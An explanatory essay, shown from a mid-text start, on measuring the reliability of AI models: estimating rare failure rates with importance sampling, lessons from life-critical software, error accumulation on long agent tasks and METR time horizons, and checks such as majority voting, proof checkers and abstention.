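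The range narrows as accuracy rises, so a sufficiently accurate model has to be consistent on the tasks in the test. But the ratio between the highest and lowest possible failure rates does not shrink. At 99.9% accuracy, the share of tasks with at least one failure in four runs could be from 0.1% to 0.4%, and that fourfold difference may matter a lot to someone who runs the system millions of times.

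The results of Humanity's First Exam are also mixed. The most accurate model was the most reliable, as the objection predicts. But the top five models were within about two points of each other in accuracy, while their family pass^4 scores spanned twelve points, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to choosing among them.

High accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show that an agent is robust, because the agent can do well on the original wording and badly on a paraphrase. Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One puts a file in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other may permanently delete shared documents.

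They also answer the objection that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas wants different ones each time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may be worse at getting around an obstacle. They say users should weight the measures to suit the job or leave some out. That is sensible for a company choosing an agent for one purpose, but it means a single overall reliability score can't rank agents for everyone.

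## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

A model could answer all 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam correctly and still fail on about one similar question in 180. Ordinary tests are too short to rule this out, and rarer failures take even more questions to find.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing on each of n independent questions. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

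(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

| Correct answers, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 544 | 0.55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

The questions have to be independent. Running the same 544 prompts six times would give 3,264 answers but would not lower the bound to 0.09%, because repetition can't reveal a systematic error on a question outside the set. The bound also applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions.

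Measuring a failure rate takes even more questions than showing that it is low. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of questions. If a model fails once in 100,000 questions and the tester wants a standard error of a tenth of that rate, the test needs about 10 million questions. The model would fail about 100 of them, give or take 10.

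Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. Over a million questions, three nines means 1,000 failures and five nines means 10. That is a difference of two orders of magnitude, though Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call it an order-of-magnitude difference in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They try to measure such low failure rates with far fewer questions.

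### Failures that cluster on a few values

Kim and colleagues turned nine grade-school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, much as *GSM-Symbolic* had done. Each template produced roughly 100,000 questions, and a formula gave the correct answer to each. The researchers tested three small models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

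A question counted as a failure only if the most common answer across 4 to 24 runs was wrong or tied with another answer. This rule leaves mainly systematic errors, so the failure rates are lower than those a user would see by asking once. On a problem about the length of a fish, Qwen failed on 0.15% of questions with four runs per question and 0.06% with sixteen.

In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of the balls are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The second fraction can take 31 values. The value 2/7 appeared in only 3% of the questions but accounted for about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures. The model was roughly 140 times as likely to fail on a question with 2/7 as on one with another value. In one example, it correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, then wrote that 2/7 of 84 is 12 instead of 24.

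Qwen's most concentrated failures came from choosing the wrong method. In one problem, a woman makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15:1, using 736 teaspoons and cups in total. The task is to find how many teaspoons of sugar she used, which is 15/16 of 736, or 690. Qwen often converted the cups into teaspoons unnecessarily, and it counted 16 teaspoons to a cup, when a US cup is 16 tablespoons, or 48 teaspoons. Its usual answer was 360. Questions with a 1 on the water side of the ratio made up a fifteenth of the set but 86% of the failures. Perhaps Qwen associates "1 cup" with the conversion tables in cookery books, though nobody tested this.

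To measure how concentrated the failures are, Kim and colleagues compare each value's share of the failures with its share of the questions:

distance = ½ Σ_v |share of failures with value v − share of questions with value v|

The distance is zero if failures are spread evenly. If a slot has 60 equally common values and every failure has the same value, the distance is 1 − 1/60, or about 0.983.

Gemini had exactly this score on a problem about harvesting fruit when the researchers took the majority answer from the largest number of votes. The slot with 60 values scored 0.983, and another slot, with nine values, scored 0.889, which is 1 − 1/9. Practically all the failures must therefore have come from a single multiplication, 35 × 43. This multiplication appears in one question out of 540, and Gemini's failure rate on the whole template was 0.095%, so the majority answer was wrong on about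 half of the questions that needed 35 × 43.

Failures did not always cluster this tightly. On a popcorn problem, where Gemini failed on 2.6% of questions, no slot had a distance above about 0.2.

### Asking the hard questions more often

If failures are concentrated in certain questions, a tester can use importance sampling, which means asking those questions more often than they would normally come up and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

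Suppose a template has one slot with 100 equally likely values. The model fails on 10% of the questions with the value 7 and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who picks 1,000 questions at random can expect one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose the tester uses the value 7 in half of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 500 have a 7, and the model fails about 50 of them. Questions with a 7 appear 50 times as often as they normally would, so each failure counts as only 1/50. The 50 failures therefore count as 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. The estimate is also much more precise because it uses 50 failures instead of one. Random picking would need about 53,000 questions to match that precision.

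In general, if P(z) is the normal chance of question z and Q(z) is the chance the tester gives it, the estimate from N questions is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ P(z) / Q(z), summed over the questions that failed

Q may miss some of the failures. Suppose the model also fails on 10% of questions with the value 63, but the tester's questions almost never include that value. The test will probably report 0.1% when the true rate is 0.2%, with a deceptively small margin of error. If a question with 63 does come up and the model fails it, that failure's weight may be so large that it dominates the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this "under-coverage" and warns that it can make an estimate collapse.

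### Finding out which questions are hard

A tester doesn't know in advance that 7 is the troublesome value. Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, which learns Q from the failures themselves:

1. Start with every value equally likely.
2. Run a batch of questions and keep the ones that failed.
3. For each slot, calculate what share of the failures had each value, weighting every failure by P/Q so that values the tester has already favoured don't gain an unfair lead.
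4. Move each value's chance a tenth of the way towards its share of the failures.
5. Repeat, for ten rounds in all. If a round has no failures, leave the chances as they are.

In the toy example, suppose the first round of 1,000 questions has one failure, on a question with the value 7. Because 100% of the failures have a 7, the chance of choosing a 7 moves a tenth of the way from 1% to 100%, reaching 10.9%. The second round should have about 11 failures, again all with a 7, which raises the chance to 19.8%. After ten rounds it is about 65%.

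To guard against missed failures, the researchers mix in some questions drawn in the original way. If these make up 10% of the total, every value keeps at least a tenth of its normal chance of being drawn, so no failure can have a weight above 10.

The method treats the slots as independent, so it can learn that 35 and 43 are both risky, but not that they are risky only together. Some of its questions therefore use harmless pairs such as 35 × 20, which makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate.

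### How much testing this saves

The saving is the number of randomly chosen questions needed for a given precision, divided by the number needed with the learned Q. These are some of the results with the most votes, when 10% of the questions came from the original distribution:

| Model | Problem | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fruit | 0.31% | 17 times |
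| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggler | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fish | 0.017% | 3.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 2.6% | None |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier, since no other pair of model and template had a saving above about 17-fold. It comes from the template where a single multiplication caused practically every failure. Rarity alone did not bring large savings. The failures of gpt-oss-20b on the fish problem were the rarest in the table, but the saving there was only 3.6-fold.

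These figures are also best cases. Kim and colleagues had already stored many answers to every question, so they knew the true rates. They tried many batch sizes, discarded settings whose margins of error were unreliable, and reported the best remaining result. A tester with a new model would have to choose the settings without knowing the true rate.

The precise estimates reveal differences that an ordinary test would miss. With 16 votes on the fish problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of questions, Gemini on 0.0328% and Qwen on 0.0614%. All three were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The models' ranking depends on the template. On a problem about placing eggs on trays, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.16% of questions, while the other two had no failures.

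The lowest measured failure rate, 0.017%, is 17 times the 0.001% limit for five-nines reliability. In nine of the 27 pairs of model and template, the model had no failures in roughly 100,000 questions, and the researchers left these pairs out of the analysis. It is therefore unclear whether failures that rare cluster in the same way.

The method would also be hard to start when failures are very rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 questions, a first round of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, leaving the method nothing to work from. Once some failures have turned up, the method reduces the testing needed to measure the failure rate, but finding the first ones can still take many questions. All three models are small and well behind the leading systems of late 2026, which presumably fail less often on such problems and would be harder to measure.

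The rates also depend on how often each question comes up. The templates make every value equally likely, but real users probably ask about halves more often than sevenths. A farmer with 35 hectares and 43 pineapples on each would get a wrong majority answer from Gemini about half the time, and most other farmers would never see the error. The importance-sampling formula works with any P, so a tester who knew what users ask could estimate the failure rate for those users.

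### What testing cannot prove about critical software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then the tester would have seen only one failure, too few for a good estimate.

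Having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Language models can share errors in the same way, as when models from two developers all read "Mooss" as "Moose".

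Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much confidence a clean record should give. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has not failed so far therefore has only even odds of running equally long again without a failure. If we count questions instead of hours, a model that has answered 544 in a row correctly has about a 50% chance of getting the next 544 right. To be 95% confident that the next 10,000 answers will all be correct, a company would first need about 190,000 correct answers in a row.

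The observer can be more confident with other evidence, such as experience with similar products, a simple design or a mathematical proof about the program. Littlewood and Strigini find that these help, but not enough to support claims of one failure in a billion hours. They also explain why software is harder to validate than a bridge. A bridge that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one, but software fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody would think to check. Gemini's trouble with 35 × 43 fits this description.

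These results concern extreme requirements, so they don't rule out testing for less strict ones. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but are quick to test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion requirement. A company that asks a language model a few thousand questions a month is in a similar position because it could run 300,000 test questions in parallel within days, provided a program can check the answers. A public chatbot lacks this advantage because its users may send more questions in a day than any test contains.

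### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a much smaller test to predict what would happen at that scale. They studied harmful behaviour, such as giving out dangerous information, which a model may never show in a few hundred queries.

Their method relies on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single run of the query produces the behaviour. A query that seems to have no effect may still have a probability of one in a million. If the behaviour is a specific text, the researchers can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for it to happen. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. To extrapolate it, they convert each probability p into a score

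ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it should keep shrinking by a third:

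| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of failure among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the share was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean 0.01% or 1%, but the forecast is still far more informative than a test with no failures. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

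They also calculated the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour, which can be high even when no single query is risky. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families and are now old. The forecasts assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt to it. The researchers did not try the method on ordinary mistakes, so it is unknown whether arithmetic errors follow the same line.

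### Reaching rare events in steps

Several studies from 2026 split a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response, for example, a tester runs a batch of prompts, keeps the 10% that produced the longest responses, and generates new prompts similar to those. The longest 10% of the new responses are roughly one-in-100 events. After five rounds, the tester has reached one-in-100,000 events with only a few hundred prompts.

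*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the results varied substantially with how they were generated, so the paper presents the probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing, by giving more of the runs to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

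Estimates of very rare events can be too high or too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on small networks, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that would trigger the output often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method, based on the networks' internal states, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on which error would be worse. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an estimate that is too high, while someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms may not.

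Working in steps requires a measure of how close the model is to failure. Response length provides one, but you can't tell from a correct answer how close the model came to getting it wrong. Gemini's correct answer to 35 × 42, for example, would not reveal that it gets 35 × 43 wrong. The share of wrong answers in repeated runs might work instead, since a question that fails in three of sixteen runs is closer to failing in most runs than one that never fails, but measuring it requires running every question many times.

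## Long tasks: how errors accumulate and how checks stop them

An error rate that hardly matters for a single question can ruin a long task, because every step is another chance to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result. It completes a 100-step task correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs 99.99% accuracy per step.

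The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chance of success s, if its accuracy per step is p:

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
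| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it handle tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single questions. Short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

### Why real tasks depart from the formula

Agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent goes wrong in 1% of its steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared runs by a GPT-4 agent from late 2023 with runs by a newer agent. The newer agent adapted to mistakes much better than the older one, which tended to repeat the action that had failed.

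Some steps also matter more than others. An agent that misreads one search result may find the same fact on another page, but it may have no way to recover a file it has deleted. If only ten of a task's 100 steps can ruin the result, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds about 90% of the time.

Both of these make long tasks easier than the formula suggests, but errors that lead to further errors make them harder. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its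 accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old mistakes carrying forward. They considered two causes, the growing length of the conversation and the errors it contained. To separate them, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

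When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect on turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But they did worse when the conversation contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that developers train models to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

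Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their further training rewards correct answers, or because the software removes their earlier chains of thought from the conversation. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models without reasoning.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and a running sum is much simpler than most work people give to agents.

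### Measuring tasks by how long people need

It is hard to count the steps in real work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

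chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish these tasks several times faster.

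At its 50% horizon, a model may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test had few very long tasks and the model solved most of them. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

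METR's updated time-horizon work, published on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced no designs that METR's staff found useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

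The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

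Horizons may be far shorter on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents perform on research tasks inside the company. They completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help, but results ranged from 79% on checking training runs to about 25% on some complex coding (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The size of the gap is doubtful, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours and Naam reconstructed it from a broader index of benchmark scores. Still, a large gap is not surprising, since real requests are often vaguer than test tasks and some may be impossible.

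### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. In survival analysis, this chance is called the hazard rate. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

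Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to be reliable:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours |
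| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

The curve fit the models of early 2025 reasonably well. Ord judged the fit about as good overall as that of METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, but did not test this formally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter instead of the predicted third. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about eleven times shorter.

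Much of that last gap comes from brittleness. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes, and such failures would be very rare under a constant hazard rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) refitted the curve as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better, because the curve was steeper without the failures on short tasks.

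Ord has since dropped the hypothesis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's conclusion of 2026 that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", which rests partly on a more flexible curve fitted by Hamilton:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.9, the 99% horizon would be about 1/110 of the 50% horizon, and at 0.6 it would be less than 1/1,000. A falling hazard rate means that more of the failures happen on short tasks, where users expect reliability.

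Zhao objects that the curve can't show how the hazard rate changes within a task. Suppose the rate is constant within each task, but the half-life is 1 hour for half the tasks and 10 hours for the rest. Overall success falls to 50% at a length of 2.6 hours. A single constant rate would then predict 7% at 10 hours, but the actual figure is 25%, because the agent completes half of the easier tasks. Mixing the two kinds of task makes the hazard rate appear to fall. The same effect could explain why people's success declined so slowly in METR's data, from about 50% at 1.5 hours to more than 20% at 12 hours. A constant rate would predict less than 1% at 12 hours.

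Repeated runs of the same task give some of the missing information. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, which suggests that many failures are systematic. Zhao used this agreement to test for a falling hazard rate. On METR's original tasks, the test ruled out a falling rate for five leading models. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer.

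So the 99% figures in the table are extrapolations and are probably too high. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What a majority vote removes

The simplest automatic check is to run a model several times and take the majority answer. If each run is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, at least two of three runs are wrong with probability

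3e²(1 − e) + e³

| Error rate of one run | After a vote of three | After a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting raises accuracy on inputs the model usually gets right and lowers it on inputs it usually gets wrong. On an input where the model fails 90% of the time, all three runs are wrong 73% of the time, and if they give the same wrong answer, a user sees unanimous agreement. Since failures tend to concentrate on particular inputs, the errors that remain after a vote are mostly on inputs the model usually gets wrong. The table counts two wrong answers as a wrong majority even if they differ, but in practice the vote would then be undecided, which would at least give the user a warning.

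In a long task, voting after every step can work much better than voting on finished answers. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time. If it does the whole task three times, at least two of the results are right only 30% of the time, so requiring a majority is less reliable than a single attempt. If it instead takes three votes at each step and follows the majority, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.03%, and it completes the task 97% of the time. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on finished answers barely increased the number of steps models could manage.

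### Running code, checking proofs and asking a second model

A vote compares a model's answers only with one another. Other checks test the answer against something outside it.

Running a program catches crashes, misspelled commands and wrong results on the inputs somebody tests. It misses errors on other inputs, which is why the faulty greedy coin program passes three random tests 43% of the time. It also misses unmet requirements that nobody wrote a test for. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. Their reasons included poor code quality and broken conventions, so the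 rejected code did not necessarily give wrong results.

A formal proof checker such as Lean is much stricter. It verifies every step and rejects a million-line proof if even one step is invalid. But it doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one the user had in mind. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because these have no negatives. A model that translates a claim incorrectly may therefore prove something easier than the original. Somebody still has to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. Proof checkers also can't be applied to most everyday questions, because these have no formal statement.

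A second model can check almost anything, including prose, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a checker flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It flags 35 errors and about 48 correct answers, and misses 15 errors. The error rate among the answers it accepts falls from 5% to 1.6%, but more than half of the answers it flags are correct. The checker will do worse if it shares the first model's weaknesses. Asking a model to check its own work has the same limitation, and in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum tasks, it did not fully stop errors from leading to more errors.

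### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting on each step can keep a model free of errors for over a million steps. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed at about eight disks. The paper's system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution correctly.

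MAKER makes a separate request to the model for every move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model has to return the next move and the new position. The software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

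1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, roughly the accuracy here, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

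The software also discarded any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. Long responses were a sign of confusion and had an error rate of around 10%. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of dangerous moves, where the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds to settle.

Several features of the experiment made this possible. The puzzle divides into tiny steps, and a short description of the disks is all the model needs for the next step, so no earlier errors remain in the prompt. Each step has one correct answer, so the software can compare votes exactly. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to choose one. They also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. In two trial runs of 10,000 moves, the model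 never got the same move wrong twice.

That last feature is essential. If the model had been right only 40% of the time on a single move, a lead of three would have selected the correct answer 23% of the time, and that one move could have ruined the whole solution. Gemini's trouble with 35 × 43 shows that ordinary arithmetic contains such inputs. Few office tasks have the other features either. When a task does divide this neatly, a short program can often do it, as one can for this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and present the puzzle as a test of the method, which could be useful for steps that are hard to program but easy to compare.

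### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by abstaining when its confidence is low. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions with high confidence and gets 2% of them wrong, and answers the other 100 with low confidence and gets 40% wrong. It makes 58 errors in total. Declining the 100 low-confidence questions would reduce that to 18, but would also withhold 60 correct answers.

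Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. If passing a question to a person costs a and a wrong answer costs L, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

1 − a/L

With costs of $2 and $50, the threshold is 96%. The rule works only if the confidence figure is calibrated and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Most agents' ratings of their own work have been poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

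Disagreement between runs can replace a stated confidence. If each run has a 10% error rate and the system answers only when three runs agree, it answers 73% of the time and is wrong in about one answer in 700. But it still gives a wrong answer whenever all three runs make the same mistake.

In a long task, an agent usually abstains by stopping to ask. If it had a 1% chance of stopping at each step, it would interrupt 63% of 100-step tasks at least once. Stopping only before actions it cannot undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, would cause far fewer interruptions and still prevent some of the most damaging errors.

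## Using a system that is usually right

Whether to use a model that is usually right depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, who or what would catch it, and whether anyone could undo it. A wrong word in a draft email does little harm, and the sender may well notice it. A tenfold error in a drug dose can kill a patient, and nobody can take back an injection. Most office work falls somewhere between these, and a company can change whether the model is suitable by changing what it allows the system to do.

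### Assisting a person or acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between systems that assist and systems that automate. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions before they take effect, while an automated customer-service agent might pay refunds without anyone reviewing its decisions. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

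For example, a shop sells a customer a $120 coat for $96 after a 20% discount. The customer returns the coat and asks for a refund, which the agent calculates as $120. This is a near miss because $120 is the price on the shop's website and would look right to anyone who didn't open the order.

If the agent issues refunds automatically, the money leaves at once. A customer who gets $24 too little will probably report it, but one who gets $24 too much has little reason to, so complaints will undercount the agent's errors. The shop can send an underpaid customer the missing $24 the same day, but recovering $24 from an overpaid customer may cost more than $24.

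If the agent only assists, a clerk sees each refund before the shop pays it. Checking is worthwhile when

error rate × share of errors the clerk catches × cost of an error > cost of a check

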